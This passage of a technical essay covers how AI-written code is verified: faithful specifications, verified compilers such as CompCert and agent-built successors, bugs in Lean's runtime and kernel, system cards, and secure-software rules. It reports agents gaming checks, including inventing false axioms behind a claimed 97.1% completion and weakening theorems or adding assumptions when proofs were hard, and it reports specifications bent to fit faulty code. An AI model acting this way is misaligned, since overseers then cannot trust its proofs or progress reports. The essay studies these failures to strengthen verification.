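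The score can also mislead in two ways. Dafny rejects an altered program if any annotation fails, including a loop invariant that callers never see, so a weak contract can get a high score. The method also measures how tightly a specification fits the code, not the requirement, so a specification that describes a bug exactly would catch every altered version.

### Using a simple program as the specification

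For some functions, the clearest specification is the kind of simple program that de Moura suggests proving a fast one against. For the maximum, it could be:

```dafny
function MaxOf(xs: seq<int>): int
  requires |xs| > 0
{
  if |xs| == 1 then xs[0]
  else if xs[0] > MaxOf(xs[1..]) then xs[0]
  else MaxOf(xs[1..])
}
```

The contract then needs one line, `ensures m == MaxOf(xs)`. That line allows exactly one answer for each list, so it can't leave out a condition, and anyone can run `MaxOf` on examples.

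Serbanuta and colleagues used this form for a VeriContest problem that reverses the digits of a 32-bit integer. The specification is a short recursive function on numbers of unlimited size that returns 0 when the result would not fit. The program uses a loop with overflow checks, and the proof shows that it matches the specification.

They had to restate all 1,007 VeriContest specifications for their own tool, which created another chance for error. Test suites confirmed 658 of the new versions. An agent reviewed most of the difficult remainder, but only a sample of 40 from one group of 178, and found no mistakes. By the earlier rule for clean samples, that group could still have an error rate of up to about 7%.

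A simple program can still misstate what the user wants, particularly if the same model wrote both versions from the same misunderstanding. It also works poorly as a specification when several answers are acceptable, such as when several routes between two towns are equally short.

### When a model sees the code first

Models often write specifications for code that already exists. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested what happens when that code may be wrong. They gave three models a written requirement and a C program, and had them write a specification for Frama-C, a verifier for C. Of the programs, all written by people, 500 were correct and 903 were wrong. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification.

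All three models wrote a specification that was valid and matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. Many of the other specifications contained syntax errors or mistakes of their own, which at least made verification fail. The dangerous result is a wrong program that verifies. How much a verified result is worth depends on how often that happens compared with correct programs verifying:

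| Model | Correct programs verified | Wrong programs verified | Verified programs that are wrong, if half of all programs are |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 39% |

The researchers turned off the models' reasoning, so these figures probably understate what the models can do. The more informative result is that, for every model, specifications that followed the faulty code outnumbered those that were merely too weak, by 27 to 6 for GPT-5.5.

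A problem about a growing diamond of cells shows how copying a program into its specification makes verification easier. The first diamond is one cell, and each later one adds every neighbouring cell. The correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1 for the nth diamond. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it copied the formula into the postcondition, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When it was also given the requirement, it defined the count step by step, and the verifier could not complete the induction needed to connect that definition to the formula. The second specification is more useful because a copied formula verifies even if it is wrong.

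Repair loops can make this worse, since changing a specification until the verifier accepts it brings it closer to what the code does. In the study, several rounds of feedback helped on correct programs, but on wrong programs GPT-5.5 ended with slightly fewer faithful specifications than it started with. Having the models first work out the contract from the requirement alone barely raised the total number of successes, from 676 to 680.

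### What people can usefully review

Only the user can judge whether a specification matches what they want, and reading formulas is a weak way to check. Lahiri (2026) reports in *Intent Formalization* that expert reviewers had labelled a specification for finding common elements "strong" even though the empty list satisfied it. Livshits worries that developers who program by loose instructions will repeatedly be asked to validate specifications and will become the weak point themselves.

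Examples are easier to judge. A request to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped build, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. The questions take seconds to answer, and the approved examples remain as tests.

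People can also review fewer specifications. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) worked on Curve25519-dalek, a library that the messaging app Signal uses. They kept the contracts of its public functions fixed and let an agent write all the internal specifications. If an internal specification is too weak, the proof of some public contract will fail, so people need to check only the public contracts and the assumptions underneath. Given the contracts and a set of trusted mathematical facts, the agent finished in 11.4 hours for $467.

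An early version of the system shows why the agent must not be able to change the contracts. It reported 97.1% of the work complete, but an audit found 11 proofs that rested on axioms the agent had invented, ten of them false. The prompt had instructed the agent not to do this. A program enforced only one rule, that the agent could not change the specification it was proving, and that rule held through all 451 rounds.

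### Security properties

For `find_records`, a complete contract fits on one line:

```dafny
datatype Record = Record(owner: string, title: string)

method FindRecords(db: set<Record>, user: string, criterion: string)
    returns (out: set<Record>)
  ensures forall r :: r in out <==>
    r in db && r.owner == user && r.title == criterion
```

If the specification left out `r.owner == user`, the verifier would require a program that shows Ana everybody's matching records. It would accept a program that never returns any records if the specification used `==>` in place of `<==>`.

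Security engineers can also state the access rule without describing the search at all. Let d₁ and d₂ be any two databases that contain the same records for Ana and differ only in other people's. The rule is that, for every search text c,

find(d₁, ana, c) = find(d₂, ana, c).

Ana's results must not depend on Bob's records. This property, called noninterference, is the standard formal definition of secure information flow. The version without the owner check violates it. A function that always returns nothing satisfies it, which is acceptable for a security property. Because noninterference compares two runs of a program and an ordinary contract describes only one, verifying it requires a special checker or a proof about two copies of the program.

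Real applications break the simple rule on purpose, for example when Bob shares a folder with Ana. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) handles this for programs that call language models. Its noninterference theorem, checked in Lean, covers programs that explicitly reclassify data, and loosening the secrecy rules does not weaken the rules on tampering. The theorem does not cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes.

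A type system can enforce a similar rule without a separate proof for each program. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an agent acts by writing Scala code, and confidential data is kept in a wrapper named `Classified`. The agent's code can work on the contents only by passing the wrapper a function, and the result comes back wrapped. The compiler rejects any function that could write a file or use the network. A restricted mode of the language bans type casts and reflection, which would let code bypass this check. In the paper's tests, agents wrote such code with no significant loss in performance. People still have to mark the right files as classified.

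Cryptographic code must also run in constant time, meaning that its running time must not depend on its secrets. Suppose a function compares a password guess with the real password one character at a time and stops at the first difference. It returns the correct answer, but its running time reveals how many leading characters were right. A contract about the returned value holds for both this function and a safe one, so proofs of correct output don't rule out the leak. Researchers treat constant time as a form of noninterference in which the attacker sees timing as well as output. *Formalization of security* (2026) lists work on this by Barthe and colleagues, including a C compiler proved to preserve constant time.

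### Specifications written in prose

In spec-driven development, which GitHub's Spec Kit follows, a model and a programmer agree on a written description of the software before the model codes it. Lahiri considers this useful for tracing code back to requirements, but points out that the requirements remain informal and no tool can check the code against them. A sentence such as "users may see only their own records" still reminds the model of the policy, which may raise the pass rate as the reminder did in LSCBench, but it guarantees nothing about the resulting program.

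Some tools also derive checks from the prose. *AfterVibe* (2026) describes how the team behind Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, has models write tests from informal requirements. The tests check only a sample of the program's possible runs, and their quality depends on how the same model interprets the requirements. *AfterVibe* itself works backwards, recovering a prose specification from the programmer's conversation with the model. It counts the specification as correct if a model can regenerate equivalent code from it. Success would show that the specification describes the program, including any bugs.

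Other projects try to turn the prose into formal statements. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a logic for statements about the order of events, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". In that work, unmodified models often produced a correct or nearly correct formula within a few attempts. The pipeline in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) first sets aside the requirements that no tool could check against its model of the system. Telling the programmer which sentences have no formal counterpart may be as useful as translating the others.

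Translating prose into a formal specification works best when the prose is already precise. Lahiri describes 3DGen, which uses language models to translate published standards for network formats into a small language designed to describe such formats. A verified tool then generates memory-safe C or Rust parsers from the result. The project has done this for 20 formats. Most business software has no such standard. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) states that nobody can formally guarantee that code matches an intention that exists only in the user's mind.

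## The compiler, runtime and proof checker underneath

Even when a specification matches the user's intention, it usually applies to source code, which a processor cannot run. A compiler translates the program into machine code, which relies on a runtime, supporting code that reserves memory and interacts with the operating system. A scan, type check or proof of the source protects users only if the machine code still has the property that was checked.

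Every guarantee therefore has a trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not cover. For the Go version of `find_records`, this base includes the `safesql` module, the Go compiler and runtime, and the database. A Dafny proof adds Dafny and its solver.

### A bounds check that disappears

This C function looks up a price in an array of 42. Apart from the names, it follows an example by Kern:

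```c
int prices[42];

int price_at(int start, int offset) {
    if (start < 0 || offset < 0) return -1;
    int i = start + offset;
    if (i < 0) return -2;
    if (i >= 42) return -3;
    return prices[i];
}
```

The function seems to reject every bad position. Suppose `start` is 2,147,483,647, usually the largest number an `int` can hold, and `offset` is 2. The sum is too large for an `int`, so on ordinary processors it wraps round to −2,147,483,647, which the check `i < 0` should catch.

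The C standard, however, classes this overflow as undefined behaviour, so it places no requirements on a program that overflows. Compilers may assume that undefined behaviour never happens when they optimise. Here neither input is negative, so without overflow the sum cannot be negative either, and the check for a negative sum looks redundant. The GCC 14.2 compiler deletes it at the first level of optimisation. The last check then lets the negative sum through because it is less than 42. Kern's program makes this call, and GCC reduces the whole program to one read from a fixed address about 8.6 billion bytes before the array.

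C allows GCC to remove a bounds check that relies on signed overflow, so the mistake is in the source code. But a reviewer who looked for a bounds check would find one there, even though the running program doesn't have it. Go and Rust define what happens when a sum overflows, so their compilers have to keep such a check.

### What a verified compiler guarantees

A compiler bug can also break a correct program, an error engineers call miscompilation. The developers of the C compiler CompCert ruled this out for most of its work by proving the compiler correct with the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq). Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* explains what they proved.

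Let S be a source program and M the code that the compiler produced from it. Write S ⇓ B if S can run with observable behaviour B. The behaviour covers the program's input and output, whether it finishes, and whether it "goes wrong" by doing something undefined. S is safe in this sense if it never goes wrong. The compiler must then satisfy

S safe ⟹ for every B, (M ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B).

In words, if the source has no undefined behaviour, everything the compiled program can do is something the source allows.

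Safety properties of S therefore carry over to the compiled program M. Suppose someone has proved that S is safe and that all its behaviours belong to a set Σ of acceptable ones, such as those in which the program never sends a password over the network. Since S is safe, every behaviour of M is also a behaviour of S, and so belongs to Σ. This argument works for any Σ, so the compiler's developers need to prove their theorem only once.

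The theorem does not make compiled code safer than its source. A C version of `find_records` that pastes the search text into the query can be free of undefined behaviour, and CompCert would preserve its injection flaw. If the source can trigger undefined behaviour, the theorem does not apply. The theorem also covers only observable behaviour, which excludes running time and memory use, so a password check that runs in constant time in the source could leak information through its timing once compiled. Ruling that out requires a separate proof.

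Whether an operation is undefined depends on the compiler's definition of the language. CompCert's C gives signed overflow a definite result, so the call to `price_at` above has no undefined behavior, and the compiled function must return −2. GCC does not guarantee that result for the same source code.

An unproved program can do one of the compiler's translations if a proved validator compares its output with its input and the compiler refuses any output that fails. CompCert does this for register allocation, which decides which values the processor keeps in its few fastest storage slots. Leroy notes that a compiler that always reports an error would also satisfy the theorem, so testers still have to check that the compiler works on useful programs.

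About 90% of CompCert's algorithms are proved correct, according to its manual. The unproved parts include some early simplification of the source code, and the assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into an executable file. Programs compiled with CompCert run about 10% slower than those compiled with GCC at its first optimisation level.

### Testing compilers with random programs

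Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, measured how often compilers mistranslate programs. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour, so each has only one correct result. A script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the executables and compares their outputs. If one output differs from the rest, the compiler that built that executable is probably at fault.

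"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The GCC version that shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

CompCert also had bugs, but only outside its proofs. Six were in the unverified code that processes the source, and its developers later extended the proofs to cover more of that code. Two more came from CompCert's model of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, and the assembler caught those. Six years of processor time spent on testing found no bugs in the verified passes, although the researchers had found bugs in the corresponding part of every other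 compiler.

Miscompilation was already rare in ordinary use. Out of a million random programs, the newest GCC in the study miscompiled about 54 and the newest LLVM, the system behind the Clang compiler, about two. According to CompCert's manual, the bugs a compiler introduces into everyday software are negligible compared with those in the source. This presumably holds for most AI-written code, given how often benchmarks find flaws in it. Compiler bugs matter more once a proof has ruled out flaws in the source, or when an attacker can choose the program being compiled.

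### Compilers written by AI agents

Until recently, a verified compiler took years of expert work. The first version of CompCert needed 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes an early sign that this is changing. The paper concerns CertiCoq, a verified compiler for Coq programs. Human experts had spent several months on a 5,300-line proof for one of its steps. Claude Opus 4.6 used that proof as a template and wrote a 7,800-line proof for a related step in about 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou guided the model but wrote none of the proof.

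Agents can also write a large compiler without proving it correct. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler that de Moura criticised for fitting its tests. They wrote it in Rust in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

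Tests guided the agents' work throughout this project, but a compiler's test suite leaves out almost every program its users will write. When the agents got stuck on the kernel, Carlini had a script compile most of its files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, so any failure could be traced to the files the new compiler had handled. By the end, fixes and new features often broke something that had worked. Carlini, who used to test systems for security holes, writes that he is uneasy about programmers deploying software they have never verified.

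In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean*, Rinard (2026) used Claude Code to build a compiler with proofs from the start. Axon, a small language inspired by Fortran, compiles to code for ARM processors. Over 34 days, Claude wrote the compiler, the definitions of both languages and the proofs, about 38,000 lines of Lean in all. Rinard did not read the verified code. One theorem closes the loophole that Leroy pointed out by guaranteeing that the compiler compiles every well-formed Axon program.

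Each optimisation step in Axon's compiler produces a new version of the program and a certificate, a list of facts relating the new version to the old one at each point. A checker that has itself been proved correct accepts the new version only if the certificate is valid, and otherwise the compiler keeps the old version. One early optimisation moved assignments out of loops on the assumption that a variable set to a constant inside a loop always has that value there. That is false if the loop sets the variable to more than one constant. The checker rejected those cases and accepted the optimisation where it was correct. An agent can therefore change the optimiser without anyone redoing a proof.

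The faults that Axon's proofs could have missed were in its model of the machine. In one case, the compiler stored values in register x18, which macOS reserves. Axon models the processor but not the operating system, so a correctness proof could easily have succeeded despite this fault. A test caught it when a program's output differed from a reference version, and Rinard added a check for reserved registers. One known mismatch remains. The model treats a combined multiply-and-add instruction as two operations with two roundings, but the processor rounds only once, so results may differ slightly from what the theorem predicts.

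*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ports the verified core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean. One expert spent about six weeks directing agents that ran GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra. Three of his 1,071 messages to them gave technical direction. The agents proved all 4,908 theorems and other obligations on the project's list.

Mistranslated statements were the greatest danger. Agents translated the definitions and theorem statements first and left most proofs for later. The project built without errors, but other agents compared it with the original and found that 1,091 theorem statements had become `True`. Lean would have accepted a one-word proof of each. This comparison was the first of 11 broad rounds of review, and the team repaired the statements before the main proof work began.

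Some errors still got through. An agent stuck on one theorem eventually proved that its statement was false, because the translation had dropped two assumptions.

To rely on the finished compiler, a reader needs to check only the final theorem, its assumptions and the definitions of C and assembly. The theorem is about the input C program and the output assembly code, and if an intermediate step were wrong, the final proof would fail. Wang and colleagues have no proof that the Lean definitions match CompCert's, but they compiled more than 18,000 programs with both compilers and found identical code at an intermediate stage every time.

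The team then gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours each to improve the Lean and Rocq compilers, with the theorem intact in both cases. Programs compiled by the improved Lean version ran 11.7% faster than those compiled by the original CompCert, and programs from the improved Rocq version ran 2.3% faster. One attempt with each is not enough to show that Lean caused the difference. Both now produce faster programs, and nobody has to re-examine the compilers for correctness, whereas Carlini's agents kept breaking their compiler as they improved it.

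Ebner (2026) removed the C compiler from the trusted base in *SafeJIT*, a small JavaScript engine with a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while the program runs. Web browsers contain such compilers, and attackers choose their input by putting JavaScript on a page. Writing the engine in a memory-safe language would not be enough, because the dangerous code is the machine code that the engine generates. Of the Chrome exploits caught in use from 2021 to 2023, 60% began with a bug in the browser's JavaScript engine.

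Agents wrote SafeJIT's 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean in four weeks. The proof covers each machine instruction in the executable file, as well as the code the engine generates as it runs. It shows that no JavaScript program can make the engine crash, for example by executing an illegal instruction or accessing memory it isn't allowed to use. GCC compiled the C, and any error it introduced would be in the file that the proof covers.

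An engine that miscalculated every sum would still satisfy the theorem, as would one that wrote to the wrong object within memory it is allowed to use. Ebner explains that the facts established inside the proof do rule out that kind of corruption, but the theorem alone does not show this. The trusted base still includes Lean, a model of the processor and a model of how Linux treats a program. A tool that translated the processor model into Lean left out a pair of brackets, which made every floating-point register eight bits wide, and the project had to correct the error. Ebner has not yet published the proofs, so outsiders cannot check them.

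| Project | Time | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's C compiler | 2 weeks | 100,000 lines of Rust | Passes 99% of most test suites |
| Axon | 34 days | 38,000 lines of Lean, 81% of them in theorems | Proof that the assembly code matches the source |
| CompCert4Lean | 6 weeks | 392,000 lines of Lean | The same, for C |
| SafeJIT | 4 weeks | 6,500 lines of C, 485,000 of Lean | Proof that the executable never crashes |

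The times are close, but the projects are not equally hard. Axon's language does not let programmers define their own procedures, CompCert4Lean had a finished proof to follow, and only Anthropic's compiler can build Linux. Nobody has yet produced a verified compiler that handles as wide a range of code as Anthropic's.

### A verified compression library

Almost every computer uses zlib, a C library that compresses data. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* describes how Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib to Lean with little human guidance. Claude wrote a readable version, ran it against the library's existing tests and then proved theorems about it. The main one is

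decompress(compress(d, level)) = d

for every compression level and all data d smaller than one gigabyte. The size limit is a by-product of how Claude built the proof, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on the result, lean-zip, in April 2026. The blogger first deleted the theorems and the documentation, so that the attacking agent would not give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent, also Claude, then set up 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. Over about 19 hours they ran the library 105,823,818 times, while other tools looked for memory errors. They found two faults and no memory error in lean-zip's own code.

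The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++ and used by every Lean program. When a program requested an enormous block of memory, the size calculation wrapped round to a small number. The runtime then reserved only a few bytes, and the program could write far more data than they could hold. All versions of Lean up to that date had the fault, and a fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

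The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. It requested as much memory as an archive claimed its contents needed, without first comparing that size with the size of the file, as the standard `unzip` tool does. A tiny file could therefore crash the program. The missing check also let a malformed archive trigger the fault in the runtime. Claude had proved nothing about the archive reader. A proof that it never requests more memory than the file's contents could need would have prevented this way of triggering either fault.

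The main theorem does not explain the clean result for the rest. It covers only data that the library compressed itself, while the fuzzers mostly supplied damaged or malicious files. It rules out a different failure, in which a user compresses a file and cannot get it back. The attacking agent, which did not know about the proofs, attributed the lack of memory errors to Lean's type system, and that seems the better explanation.

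### False proofs that Lean accepted

The runtime fault affected running programs but left Lean's proofs intact. Three months later, the proof checker itself turned out to be faulty. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof step, accepted the disproof and listed no axioms behind it. So did Nanoda, an independently written checker.

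*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that on 28 July a programmer using the name kiranandcode traced the disproof to a fault in the kernel. When checking a certain kind of definition, the kernel failed to confirm that an expression reading a field of a data structure referred to the right kind of structure. Exploiting this fault made it possible to prove anything, including 0 = 1. De Moura submitted a fix the same day, and the next day's test version of Lean included it. The fault was present in version 4.31.0 and all earlier versions.

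Exploiting it required running code inside Lean while Lean checks a project, which Lean projects and their libraries normally do. A malicious library could therefore have given its users false proofs. Brossard advises anyone with security-critical proofs to check them again with the repaired kernel. This takes little effort, because the proofs already exist and a computer can recheck them without a model.

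In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, reported a different kind of fault. Lean can evaluate a function by following its logical definition or by running compiled code. For extreme inputs, a low-level function that extracts part of a text returned nothing when evaluated by its definition but the whole text when compiled. A user who let Lean draw conclusions from both methods could derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The company demonstrated this with a one-screen proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

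The kernel was not at fault this time. A proof can use the result of compiled code only through an extra axiom, which amounts to trusting the compiler. That axiom appears when a user has Lean list the axioms a proof depends on. Lean's developers fixed the memory error behind the mismatch about three hours after the report, and the mismatch itself five days after the report. Versions up to 4.33.1 have the fault.

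Proofs that avoid the extra axiom are still valid, but the fault also affects verified programs. A theorem about a Lean program concerns its logical definition, while users run the compiled version. If the two disagree on some input, the program can misbehave even though the theorem is true. CompCert4Lean, for example, runs as compiled Lean code.

Coq has had such faults too. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, cite an average of one critical bug a year. They are not much worried, because CompCert's developers would not set out to exploit such a bug. To exploit one by accident, they would have to write a false proof that looked innocent to readers and caused errors too rare for tests to catch.

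That reasoning depends on an honest author, as Kern's does. An agent told to get a proof past the checker may try whatever works. Rinard saw Claude weaken theorems, add assumptions and leave parts unproved when a proof was hard, and the agent working on Curve25519-dalek invented false axioms. Brossard quotes de Moura on the Collatz episode as saying "This is going to keep happening", because AI systems are so good at exploiting faults in kernels. They can also find faults in other parts of Lean, as when Trail of Bits came across the text function while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

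### Making the trusted base smaller

A second checker helps only when it rejects a false proof that the first accepts. Lean and Nanoda both accepted the Collatz disproof, so running two checkers gives limited protection. It is still worth doing, because a false proof has to get past both, and some kernel faults will exist in only one. Trail of Bits recommends further work on alternative kernels, including lean4lean, which is written in Lean.

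Listing a proof's axioms takes one command and catches more of the ordinary cheating. It exposed the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and would have exposed the invented axioms in the Curve25519-dalek proofs. Wang and colleagues ran it over all 75,348 declarations in CompCert4Lean and found only Lean's three standard axioms. SafeJIT's list is longer because one of its proof tools relies on a compiled checker, which adds Lean's compiler to SafeJIT's trusted base. Listing axioms does not reveal a kernel fault, as the Collatz disproof showed, or a theorem whose statement has become `True`.

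Checking each translation removes the most code from the trusted base. With a verified validator, nobody needs to trust the optimiser, regardless of its size or author. The same approach can cover steps that have no proof. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, offers Valex, a tool that checks the finished executable for assembler and linker errors. SafeJIT's method removes the compiler, assembler and linker from the trusted base, but it took about 75 lines of proof for each line of C, and some of those proofs need repair whenever a new build moves the machine code inside a function.

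Moving a proof to another system may only replace one set of trusted tools with another. CompCert4Lean's verified core depends on Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime instead of Rocq's kernel and the OCaml compiler. CompCert4Lean also needs unproved code to pass data between the new core and the parts of CompCert it reuses.

The models of the processor and the operating system have to be trusted whatever the method, because a proof that relies on them cannot show that they match the real machine. CompCert's model omitted a size limit, Axon's did not account for a reserved register, and SafeJIT's had registers of the wrong width. Tests on real machines exposed the first two errors. Even with a complete proof, a team therefore has reason to compile programs, run them and compare the results with those of another compiler, as Csmith does.

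## What model developers report and what rules require

Few people who receive a program from a model can test its compiler or audit a proof checker, so they rely on evidence from others. The companies that sell the models could supply that evidence, and the agencies and lawmakers who regulate software could require it.

### Code security in system cards

A system card is the document in which an AI company describes the tests it ran on a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. Its section "Secure and defensive coding" measures how often Anthropic's filter for requests that might help an attacker also blocks defenders, not how secure the model's code is. The company sampled security-related sessions with two older Claude models, had a language model pick out the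 purely defensive ones, and counted how many the filter would block. Fable 5.1's filter blocked fewer than Fable 5's and more than Opus 5's.

The chapter's capability tests measure how well the model can attack software. Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in Firefox 147 into working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts. On fully patched open-source projects, it caused at least a memory-safety crash in 78.7% of trials. The card's table of contents lists many coding benchmarks, but no heading refers to flaws in the code the model writes.

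OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar emphasis. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The headings in the card's first nine chapters include "Coding Deception", in a part about misleading users, but none concerns vulnerabilities in generated code. The cybersecurity headings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also concern the model's capabilities. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through Anthropic's November card section by section. Its heading closest to the security of generated code concerns whether the model publishes harmful content to public package registries, from which programmers download libraries.

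The likely reason is that companies use these cards to justify releasing a model, and they worry most about severe misuse and loss of control. An injectable query in a customer's web shop is a smaller danger, and the customer can fix it. But the cards don't give buyers the developer's own estimate of how often the model writes such queries.

Developers rarely report construction-time evidence either. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and, as a separate achievement, helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A model that can formalise that proof could presumably also prove something useful about a software migration.

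Buyers can turn to outside tests. In the Endor Labs benchmark, Endor Labs tells each agent to follow security best practices but not that the missing code is security-critical. Each agent gets one attempt per task. Compagna (2026) published the company's September results, and Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* added the newest Claude model:

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
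|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

These percentages all fit a set of 179 tasks, so Fable 5.1 beat Astra on security by about five tasks. The last row is hard to compare with the others because Endor Labs removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions after finding that the model had recalled the official fix from training. These removals probably account for most of the drop in working code, and they make the 57% an unreliable sign of progress.

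The model that exploited Firefox in 98% of attempts in the system card's tests wrote secure code for 37% of these tasks. Fable's filter passes flagged requests to an older model, which may have lowered the score a little, but a gap this large suggests that knowing how to attack code does not reliably make a model write secure code.

### Rules for software makers

Official texts could require better evidence, and some nearly do. They differ in whether they require a way of working, a test result or a property of the finished product.

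In its 2023 secure-by-design guidance, CISA asks manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to be open about flaws in their products. A more concrete list of bad practices, which CISA and the FBI published in 2024, includes putting user input directly into the text of a SQL query and starting a new product in a memory-unsafe language when a safe alternative is readily available. The Python version of `find_records` does the first of these, and the list applies whether a person or a model wrote the code. A manufacturer can use a compiler or a build check to prevent both practices. The guidance is voluntary, and CISA does not inspect products for compliance.

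Version 1.1 of the Secure Software Development Framework, published in 2022 by NIST, the US standards institute, describes practices such as choosing compiler settings, reviewing code, testing the executable program and recording where components came from. It leaves the choice of tools to the software producer. A company could follow every practice and still ship `find_records` with its flaw if the reviewer and the tests both missed it.

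In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, SP 800-218A, for organisations that build or buy AI models and systems. Its additional tasks include protecting training data and model weights. NIST chose not to separate AI-generated source code from code written by people, because producers should check all source code before using it. That is sensible for whoever ships the program, but it leaves the checking to the recipient and doesn't ask the model's developer to deliver anything that would make it easier.

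The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a binding law, combines the approaches. A manufacturer must assess a product's risks, ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and protect its data from unauthorised access. It must test the product regularly, list at least its top-level software components, and keep technical documentation that includes test reports. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, but stricter procedures apply to riskier categories.

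The act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

An injection flaw that nobody has noticed is not a "known" vulnerability, but a product that shows one user everybody's records would still be hard to reconcile with the duty to prevent unauthorised access. The act covers products sold on the EU market, so it mostly would not apply to a search function that runs only on a company's own website, but it probably would if the same function were behind a phone app that the company distributes.

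| Text | Binding | What it requires | Separate rule for generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance and bad practices | No | Mainly properties of the product | No |
| NIST framework, version 1.1 | Not by itself | A process | No |
| NIST profile for generative AI | Not by itself | A process for AI models and systems | No, by choice |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Properties, a process and test records | No |

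Treating human-written and generated code alike is probably right, since an injectable query does the same damage in either. Under the act, a company that markets a product under its own name is responsible for the code, even if a model wrote it. The company therefore has a reason to ask for evidence with each generated program, although no text in the table requires a model to supply any.

### Older ways to deliver evidence

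Computer scientists worked out how to accept a program from an untrusted author long before language models could write one. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University proposed proof-carrying code so that an operating system could safely load small programs from users directly into its core. Loading them there makes the system faster, but a bad program could crash the machine.

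In Necula and Lee's scheme, the operating system publishes a safety policy, such as which memory a program may read, and the user supplies machine code with a proof that it obeys the policy. The system works out from the code and the policy what must be proved, then checks that the proof establishes exactly that. If an attacker alters the code in transit, either the code no longer matches its proof or it still obeys the policy. Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select network messages. Checking each proof took between 1 and 3 milliseconds, once, and the filters then ran without safety checks to slow them down.

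A model fits the role of untrusted author well. The scheme is easiest to apply when one policy covers every program, as with memory safety. It is harder to apply to `find_records`, because the recipient cannot tell from the code who may see which records.

Signed build records help a company check whether the file it runs came from the source code that people reviewed. SLSA, a framework that began at Google and now belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation, defines a record that contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished file and identifies its source and build instructions. At the relevant SLSA level, a separate build service signs the record and keeps its signing key out of reach of the build steps, so an agent that writes those steps cannot forge the record. The signature does not show that the code is safe, because a build service will sign a program full of injection flaws.

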